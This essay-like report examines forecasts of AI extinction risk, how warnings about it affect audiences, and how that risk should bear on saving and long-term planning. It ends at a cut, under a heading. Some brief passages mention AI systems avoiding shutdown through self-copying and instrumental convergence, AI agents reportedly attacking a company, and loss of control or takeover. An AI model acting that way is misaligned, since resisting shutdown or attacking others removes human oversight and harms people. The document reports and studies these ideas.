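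Readers should check what each survey counts as a catastrophe. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks from AI more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, which makes the 10% figure less alarming than it sounds next to 1%.

Timelines differ just as widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. By contrast, the AI Futures Project said in the title of its November 2026 update that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, will probably happen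 in 2027 after all. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites that update.

Some of this spread reflects each person's own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Most of the panel's forecasts still fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders.

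The wording of a question can also change the answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that AI researchers give substantially different forecasts when surveyors phrase the question differently. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that the public gave estimates about a million times lower when answering in odds ("1 in 1,000") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that forecasters and experts were probably less affected, but had no test to cite.

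Asking AI models doesn't solve the problem. The title of *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) sums up the answers of 241 models to the question from the 2023 survey. The models learned from what people have written, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

All this makes it unreasonable to be confident in any particular number, including a very low one. Suppose a listener thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. Her own estimate should be the average, about 10%, so the disagreement gives her more reason to worry than the low estimate alone would. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts, concludes that none is especially reliable, so they neither rule AGI in nor rule it out in the near future. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for and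 against a risk. An estimate of 5% doesn't by itself show whether a person has good evidence on both sides or almost none on either.

### Biases toward doom

People can overestimate a danger because they have heard a good story about it. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter describes a 1982 experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland was, followed by a break in US-Soviet relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. A detailed account of how AI takes over, with dates and a plot, may seem more likely than the bare claim for the same reason.

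People who choose to study extinction were often already worried about it. Before a public discussion of AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate of the risk was 50.5%, while AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, though the question had changed slightly and AI had improved in the meantime. Selection also affected the 2022 tournament, where about 42% of the experts but 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger.

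Tournament participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Some may simply expect the worst, but others may have reasoned that governments respond badly to every kind of danger.

Some critics offer psychological explanations for belief in extinction. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that people in AI safety may be biased because, if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. He added that stories of salvation and damnation have always given people a sense of meaning. Superforecasters, he argued, would lose little by raising their estimates of the risk to 2% or 3%.

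This is plausible, but it has the same weakness as the campaigners' explanation of disbelief. The commenter did not measure anyone's sense of importance, and a surgeon may enjoy feeling important and still be right about her patients. Superforecasters have motives too, since many are proud of staying calm when others predict dramatic change and might be embarrassed to predict the end of the world. Showing that either group holds its beliefs for the sake of its self-image would require evidence that it ignores contrary facts.

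### Forecasters who were paid to look

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The participants forecast dozens of events, discussed their reasons, and could earn money by persuading others. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

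In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say it would be puzzling that the two sides persuaded each other so little if the participants had weighed the evidence like ideal reasoners. It is less puzzling if they mostly looked for support for what they already thought, since a wrong forecast for 2100 won't embarrass them any time soon. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. These findings suggest bias among the alarmed, but the explanation applies to both sides, because neither changed its view much.

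The failure to agree cannot fairly be blamed on psychology alone. Former participants mentioned more ordinary obstacles. They discussed difficult subjects in written comments, and one recalled often waiting over a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI won gold that July. On four such measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with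 24.6% for the experts.

This does little to vindicate the more worried group, since both groups were also too optimistic about green technology and were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Participants who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly. Being good at predicting the next three years apparently doesn't show whose estimate for 2100 we should trust. It may be too early to tell, since many more of the questions have answers due in 2030.

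### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller project that tried harder to bring the two sides together. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly investigate why they disagree. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, including by video call. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism.

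They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which here covered extinction and also a collapse of civilization.

| Group | Median hours of work | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Many participants said their small changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. Such stubbornness isn't unique to debates about extinction. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported changing their beliefs, while 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

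The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that sceptics and people concerned about AI risk largely agreed that powerful AI is possible. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, which the sceptics expected in 2450 and the concerned group in 2045.

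The groups also differed over how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter suggested that this was unavoidable, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when a prediction requires them.

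The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. If so, the sceptics would become more worried, and if not, the concerned group would become less worried. Yet on average they expected one of their best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

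The sceptics do not fit the campaigners' third premise well. They spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, well over twice as long as the concerned group, and they could summarize their opponents' arguments. They also gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, compared with 40% in the concerned group, so they weren't treating the future as safe. This counts against the reply a campaigner might make, that 2450 is a comfortable date for someone who won't live to see it.

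They also partly support the first premise, since many of them regarded their own estimates as worryingly high. A 0.12% chance of extinction means about 10 million expected deaths, so a person can share their doubts and still want governments to work on the problem. But they deny that extinction is likely soon, and campaigners who want people to plan for it in the next decade would still have to persuade them that it is.

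### What AI experts know about the arguments

Some experts may be sceptical because they have never studied the case for concern. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. Their answers formed two clusters. People in one saw future AI as a tool we can control and switch off, and people in the other saw it as an agent that may develop its own drives. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast debates about AI, also looks for the source of the disagreement in each side's assumptions.

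Only 21% of the experts knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to say that people overstate the catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (*r* = −0.23, or about 5% of the variation). Of those familiar with research on how to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the others.

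Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But the causation could run the other way, since people who worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. He also had each participant read one of four short texts, including a vivid warning about the near future and an ordinary news article that did not mention extinction. None changed their views by a statistically significant amount. Five minutes of reading may be too little to change an expert's mind, and only 87 people reached that part of the survey.

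Many of the sceptics also took the risks seriously. While 43% of respondents said that people overstate the catastrophic risks, 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. However, only about one in ten of the people Field contacted took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

### Telling resistance from doubt

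A person who doubts for good reasons should respond to new evidence. Bowes (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, measured the rigidity of people's political beliefs by how little they changed their minds in response to evidence. Nobody knows exactly how much a person should change her estimate of extinction risk, but she can say beforehand what evidence would change it, and then change it if that evidence appears. Both sides took the first of these steps when they agreed on the METR question.

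Sceptical forecasters have changed their minds about AI in general. In 2025, and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters had expected less and moved further, as we would hope if their doubts were reasoned. This doesn't show that they would also respond to evidence about extinction.

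Reasoned doubt also requires equal standards for welcome and unwelcome claims. One of Field's participants objected that nobody can predict the future by extending a line on a graph. The objection is fair if he also makes it when someone extends a line to promise cheap energy or a cure for cancer. People who believe the risk is high have to meet the same standard. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, said that such tournaments seemed trustworthy. He noted that the results were awkwardly far below his own estimate and asked whether there was any reason to doubt them. There were some reasons, such as the difficulty of rewarding people for forecasts about 2100, but he would have needed to look for them just as hard if the results had been 50%.

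A third sign is whether someone can state the opposing case in a way its supporters would accept. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration generally could. But according to a commenter who compared their summaries, the sceptics left out the first point on the concerned group's list, that survival requires many things to go right. Field found gaps on both sides. For example, the experts most worried about AI knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others.

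None of these tests is conclusive. A clever person can describe her opponents' views perfectly and still believe what suits her. The tests are most useful when applied to people who have studied the arguments, since others may fail only because they are uninformed. At least some sceptics who have studied the arguments seem to have reached their view by reasoning.

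## What warnings do to those who hear them

Few people will ever spend 80 hours studying the risk from AI. Most will read a headline or hear part of an interview. Some campaigners think people act only when they are scared, and others think fear makes them stop listening. Psychologists have studied this question since the 1950s, mostly by testing frightening messages about health.

### Threat, then efficacy

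The standard account is the Extended Parallel Process Model, which Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, someone who hears a warning first judges how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems minor, she ignores the warning. If it seems serious, she judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether she can take it.

*Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* applies the model to drivers. A driver frightened by a warning puts his phone away if he thinks that he can stop texting and that stopping would keep him safe. Otherwise, he may tell himself that he can text and drive safely, which reduces his fear but not the danger. People can also reduce their fear this way by avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or playing down the threat, according to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional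 Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*.

If the model is right, the same person may act on one warning and dismiss another that is just as frightening, because only the first gave her something useful to do. Denial should be most common when the threat is high and efficacy is low, as seems to be the case with a warning of extinction. The woman with the pension could sign a petition in a minute, but she may well doubt that it would stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Participants in Coleman and colleagues' surveys also thought governments could do far more about extinction than typical citizens could.

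### Does fear backfire?

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who had seen a frightening message with people who had seen a less frightening one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards what the message recommended (*d* = 0.29). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the frightening message would be closer to its advice about 58% of the time.

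The researchers tested two versions of the claim about efficacy. In the strong version, a frightening message with no information about efficacy makes people less inclined to follow its advice. In the weak version, the message is only less effective than one that includes that information.

| Type of message | Samples | Average effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a statement about efficacy | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
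| Doesn't include one | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommends something people do once | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommends something people must repeat | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |

These results support the weak version and contradict the strong one. Messages without a statement about efficacy still helped on average, and the researchers found no circumstances in which frightening messages reliably backfired.

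In 21 samples where experimenters had used at least three levels of fear, highly frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones (*d* = −0.05). This result doesn't support the idea that people can cope with moderate fear but shut out a message that is too frightening. However, the confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so extra fear could still have done some harm or some good.

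Predictions from terror management theory about messages that mention death did no better. When a message mentioned death and also asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, the average effect was slightly negative (−0.11). The confidence interval runs from −0.41 to 0.18, so this may well be chance. If the effect is real, it should worry campaigners who address AI developers more than those who address the public, because developers are being asked to give up work they are proud of. Bengio's account of why he avoided the subject would be consistent with such an effect.

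The comparison between messages with and without efficacy statements is weaker evidence than the experiments themselves, because it compares studies that may also have differed in other ways. Some people may have reacted defensively even though the average effect was positive, and the effects varied greatly between samples. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, but only 9% of the articles they analyzed were unpublished, so the true effect could be smaller than 0.29.

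In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, frightening messages increased it by one standard deviation, more than three times their average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A warning may therefore upset many people without changing their behaviour. Most of the experiments measured outcomes on the same day, so they provide little evidence about how long any distress lasts.

Health researchers still disagree about whether to use fear. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours it, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers it ineffective. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* supports the opponents, saying that fear changes behaviour only in the rare circumstances when people feel both threatened and able to respond. It cites a review that found greater benefits from messages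 that raise efficacy than from those that arouse fear. Both camps would tell people what works, but they disagree about whether frightening people is worthwhile when there is little to offer them, as is often the case with warnings about extinction.

About four-fifths of the samples in the meta-analysis concerned health, where people can often protect themselves, for instance by getting a vaccine. Only 13 samples concerned the environment or society, with an average effect of 0.24 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.45). People cannot individually protect themselves from human extinction, so warnings about it may be less effective than the health results suggest.

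### Warnings about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison, since no one can stop it alone. In 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published two experiments on why dire warnings about it might fail. They started from the theory that people need to believe the world is just, meaning that good people are generally rewarded and bad people punished. A warning that innocent children will suffer contradicts that belief, and people might protect it by doubting the warning.

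In one experiment, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Those who read the dire ending became more sceptical if they believed strongly in a just world, while those who read about solutions became less sceptical. In the other, 45 people unscrambled sentences that presented the world as just or unjust, then watched alarming videos about the climate. Those who had unscrambled the sentences about a just world were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

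An extinction warning should provoke this defence more than almost any other warning, since extinction would kill every child, whatever anyone deserves. But both experiments were small. The one with the videos had about 22 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only an effect of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more. The two articles also differed in whether they offered solutions, so the students' sense of whether anything could be done could explain their reactions, without any belief in a just world.

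A much larger study, which Madalina Vlasceanu and many colleagues published in 2024, tested 11 ways of encouraging action on climate change with 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a gloomy message designed to provoke negative emotions. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort. To measure effort, they had participants do a tedious task of picking out numbers, and planted real trees for each page completed.

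Of the 11 messages, the gloomy one increased information sharing the most, by about 12%. The effects on belief were small, and the largest, a 2.3% gain, came from making climate change feel closer. None of the messages increased the number of trees people earned, and several, including the gloomy one, reduced it. This could be because gloom discourages effort, or because people who had just spent time on a message had less patience left for a dull task.

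For campaigners, the difference between a warning's effect on sharing and its effect on effort matters more than the size of either. A frightening post about AI may spread widely because sharing it takes no effort, and the people who wrote it could easily mistake that for progress.

### A finite pool of worry

Some critics object to warnings of extinction because they hold people's attention. If people can worry about only so much at once, worry about extinction would displace worry about harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Psychologists call this limit a finite pool of worry, an idea that Elke Weber applied to climate change.

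*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the objection in three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would all be written in the same style.

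The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, although those ratings should have fallen if people had a fixed amount of worry. The increase was 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, where it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

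One result fit the objection. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought the immediate harms would matter less if they happened, rating them 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this difference just missed the usual threshold for significance. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 in the other direction. The *p*-value for that difference implies a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely to be the general effect.

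All groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe. More surprisingly, they rated the two about equally for impact. This looks like scope insensitivity again, though a scale that stops at 10 may leave too little room between a serious harm and the end of humanity.

The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* argues that such worries generally add up instead of competing. It points out that Hoes called extinction "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, so any bias of hers probably ran against the campaigners. The experiments are better evidence that there is no large distraction than they are for the post's general claim, because participants rated each harm separately and could rate them all highly. People have much less freedom to favor everything when they decide which charity to support or which article to read.

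Politicians and foundations also have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but says it leaves questions about funding and regulation open. In September 2026, Salon quoted the AI researcher Timnit Gebru as saying that talk of a "machine-god" is meant to distract people from autonomous weapons, climate damage and layoffs. She seems to have in mind something like this effect on funding and regulation, and a survey of the public could not show whether she is right about legislators.

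### Extinction against jobs and children

Even if warnings of extinction do no harm, other messages might work better. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a test of 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so each person saw every message three or four times.

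Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst, ranking last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper concludes that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to build support for regulating AI.

This method measures only how messages compare with each other. One of the six themes must come last even if all of them persuade people, and the study did not record whether participants changed their beliefs or took any action. A theme's average can also depend heavily on one message. The mental health theme scored poorly mainly because people disliked a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

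People may also find a message compelling without acting on it. In the campaigners' own focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The paper attributes the weak performance of messages about extinction partly to people's defences against thoughts of death, but it didn't test this. People may simply have found the messages about jobs more believable. The researchers also work for organizations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, but that is no reason to reject the ranking, which goes against what many people worried about AI would like to hear.

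The paper mentions an example that fits its own argument poorly, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed Americans the effects of a nuclear war and, according to the paper, influenced opinion and policy. The paper's explanation is that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If so, viewers could bear to watch the end of their world when they could picture it, which suggests that extinction is hard to think about more because people struggle to picture it than because the thought is too painful.

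### An evening at Harvard

People might respond differently to a full argument than to a headline. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the audience's answers before and after the event.

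Respondents were asked twice how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Fifty-four (61%) didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

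| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

None of the people hearing such a message almost for the first time lowered their estimates, as some should have if people generally defended themselves against it. They also became more confident in their answers. Two self-described experts did lower their estimates, but two are too few to tell us anything about experts.

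But these people had chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in its title, and anyone who can't bear the subject would have stayed at home. About 180 people attended, of whom 89 answered both surveys and 40 answered only the first. If some of those 40 left because they disliked what they heard, the results from the other 89 would make the talk look more persuasive than it was. There was no comparison group. The speaker co-wrote the paper, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with him even in an anonymous poll. Nobody surveyed them again a month later or asked whether the talk had upset them.

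The event does show that a speaker can present a frightening argument at length to willing listeners without most of them rejecting it. Field's short texts, by contrast, didn't measurably change the views of AI experts. The difference may come from the hour of discussion, the speaker or the audience, and only a randomized experiment could separate their effects.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, a warning reached a much larger audience that hadn't chosen to hear one. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade." International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that two senior researchers at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, then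 made their own statements.

| Who | What could happen | Chance given | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, describing what AI developers believe | AI kills everyone | None | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger, giving his own view | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Marks, describing what AI developers believe | Human extinction or something similarly bad | None | Possibly in the next few years |

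Only Hubinger gave a number, and his period is several years longer than Coxon's. A listener who combined their statements into "more than 10% by 2030" would come away with a claim that neither man made. Hubinger didn't say how he would spread the risk over time, but if a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, roughly 3 percentage points would fall before the end of 2029. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* gave readers a different figure, reporting Hubinger's estimate as under 10%, which would be compatible with almost no risk.

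People could also easily misunderstand the timing of the danger. Hubinger said that current models pose a low risk and that he worried about future AI that improves itself. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, but losing control of AI is not the same as extinction and may not lead to it immediately.

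Under the standard model, these warnings should have provoked much denial. The threat could hardly have been greater, and Hubinger said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, but he doubted that the industry was on track to stop the race, and ordinary readers could not impose a ban themselves.

Some people rejected the message. Donald Trump called the idea of an AI apocalypse a "hoax", and an essay in Salon suggested that the companies were appealing to investors and avoiding responsibility for their products. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said she was shocked, but added that some of the messaging could be marketing before the companies went public. Coxon had anticipated this. He wrote that it was not a marketing stunt and that executives sounded calmer in the press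 than in private, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* also reports. Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Broad and Metz that people still discuss AI in terms that predate today's systems.

A psychologist could describe each of these reactions as a way of controlling fear. But we would also expect a calm person who had seen a lot of advertising to suspect a company's motives. Nobody measured how frightened these critics were or what they had thought beforehand, so we can't tell from their comments which explanation is right.

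Many people saw the warnings. Coxon's thread had tens of millions of views, and Hubinger's first post had more than 10 million. This is consistent with the climate study, in which gloomy messages spread well. View counts don't show how many people believed the posts, and they may include people who scrolled past in disgust.

The Politico and Quinnipiac polls don't show what the warnings changed either, because both came after Coxon's resignation and neither has an earlier measurement for comparison. The two polls also asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether concern grew during September.

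Even asking the same question in August and again in late September would not show what caused a change in opinion, because the change could be due to any one of several events or to all of them together. In July, nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for regulation, and OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist warned that AI was advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control it. Two days after the resignation, Anthropic said it had stopped several attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons.

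A pollster already interviewing people throughout that week could do better by comparing Monday's respondents with Wednesday's. The two groups would need to be similar in other ways, and the result would still include the effect of any other news from those days. The pollster would learn more by also asking what people thought they could do about the danger, how they were sleeping, and whether they had done anything differently since.

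## Planning when the future may be cut short

In September 2026, a half-joking opinion column in The Irish Times asked why anyone should invest in a pension when there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone before the 2030 World Cup. (Hubinger had given that figure for the next decade, not the next four years.) The column doesn't show that anyone has stopped saving, but its question applies to any plan whose benefits come years later. For example, a sea wall built against floods in 2046 will protect nobody from them if humanity dies out in 2035.

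Suppose an engineer wants her town to start paying for such a wall now. Neighbours who expect AI to kill everyone soon may see no point in it. If she admits, to win them over, that the wall is useful only if humanity survives, other neighbours who find the idea of imminent extinction absurd may stop trusting her judgment about floods. The two groups may never agree about AI, but both could use the same arithmetic to work out how much a near-term danger should change the plan.

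### How survival probabilities fall

The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance that extinction happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Humanity survives one year with probability 1 − *h*, and *t* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*t* if the rate stays the same.

| Hazard rate | Chance of surviving 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 1% a year | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
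| 2.6% a year (10% every four years) | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 10% a year | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, the floods of 2046 still deserve about four-fifths of the attention they would otherwise get. At 10% a year, they deserve about an eighth. Most people's estimates are much lower. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' first survey gave a 5% chance of extinction in 100 years, which is about 0.05% a year and leaves a 99% chance of reaching 2046. Someone who believes this has almost no reason to skip the sea wall because of extinction. The risk can be a reason to skip it only for people who think the danger is both large and close.

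A constant rate is a strong assumption. Some people think the danger is greatest in the few years when developers first build AI more capable than humans, and that humanity will be fairly safe if it gets through them. They should count a 10% risk once, not every four years.

People who are unsure of the hazard rate should average the survival probabilities, not the rates. Suppose the engineer thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% a year. Humanity's chance of lasting 20 years is 98% at the low rate and 12% at the high one, so her estimate should be the average, 55%. Using the average rate of about 5% would give only 35%. If people are still here in 2046, there is also an 89% chance that the rate was the low one. Her uncertainty is therefore a reason to plan further ahead than the average rate would justify.

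### What happens to the pension

At a real return of 4% a year, each dollar the 35-year-old woman saves will grow to $3.24 in 30 years. A single 10% risk of extinction during that time lowers the expected value to $2.92. If the 10% risk recurs every four years, the expected value is $1.47, which is still more than the dollar she put in. The expected value would fall below a dollar only if humanity's chance of lasting 30 years were less than 31%. Even someone who believed there was a 70% chance of extinction in the next few years, and no danger afterwards, would expect to get back 97 cents on each dollar.

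However, she will never receive $1.47, because either everyone will be dead and she will need no money, or she will be alive and have $3.24 for each dollar she saved. The danger makes her pension less likely to pay out, but if humanity survives, the pension will buy as much food and heating as it would have without the danger. Wrongly spending the money would also be a worse mistake than wrongly saving it, since she may be poor for decades if the world goes on but will only have missed some holidays if it ends.

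A simple economic model shows how much less she should save. Suppose her life has two equal halves, work and retirement, and doubling her spending always adds the same amount to her well-being. If extinction is her only reason to discount the future, she should save a share *p*/(1 + *p*) of her income, where *p* is the chance that humanity lasts until she retires.

| Danger over 30 years | *p* | Share of income to save | Cut in saving |
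|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 50% | |
| A single 10% risk | 0.90 | 47% | 5% |
| 10% every four years | 0.45 | 31% | 38% |

The cuts are more informative than the shares, which are unrealistically high because most people spend longer working than retired. A person who accepts a single 10% risk should hardly change her saving, and an observer would be unlikely to notice. Her pension contributions are therefore poor evidence that she has ignored or disbelieved the warning.

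### Dying alone and dying together

Someone saving for retirement already runs some risk of dying before she retires, from illness or an accident. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares that risk with the risk of human extinction. In its economic model, each person faces a constant yearly risk *m* of dying, and humanity faces a constant yearly risk *M* of dying out. A purely selfish person multiplies the value of anything she would consume in *t* years by (1 − *m*)^*t*(1 − *M*)^*t*, so she treats the two risks alike. If she cares about her descendants as much as herself, and births in the family exactly replace deaths, she multiplies it only by (1 − *M*)^*t*, because her children can spend her savings if she dies, but extinction would kill them too.

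Growiec and Prettner conclude that people become more impatient when they acknowledge the danger of extinction, and so have less incentive to invest in preventing it. They present this as one reason humanity spends too little on preventing catastrophes. If they are right, people could neglect the danger without denial or distorted thinking.

The effect is probably too small to explain much of the neglect. If someone believes there is a 5% chance of extinction within a century, the danger adds only 0.05 percentage points to their yearly discount rate. That is small compared with the average of about 33% a year found in experiments, according to a meta-analysis that Growiec and Prettner cite, or the 5% or so that economists usually assume in models of the whole economy.

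The paradox also depends on the danger lasting. At a constant risk of 10% a year, people who survive this year can expect about 10 years in total, counting this one. At 1% a year, they can expect about 100. Removing one percentage point of this year's risk therefore adds ten times as much expected survival time in the safer world, as the paradox implies. But the dangerous world has more risk to remove, and the first percentage point may be much easier to remove there. Halving this year's risk adds about half a year to expected survival in either world. And if the danger is confined to the next decade, anyone who survives it can expect a long future, which gives people a very strong incentive to prevent extinction now.

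### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

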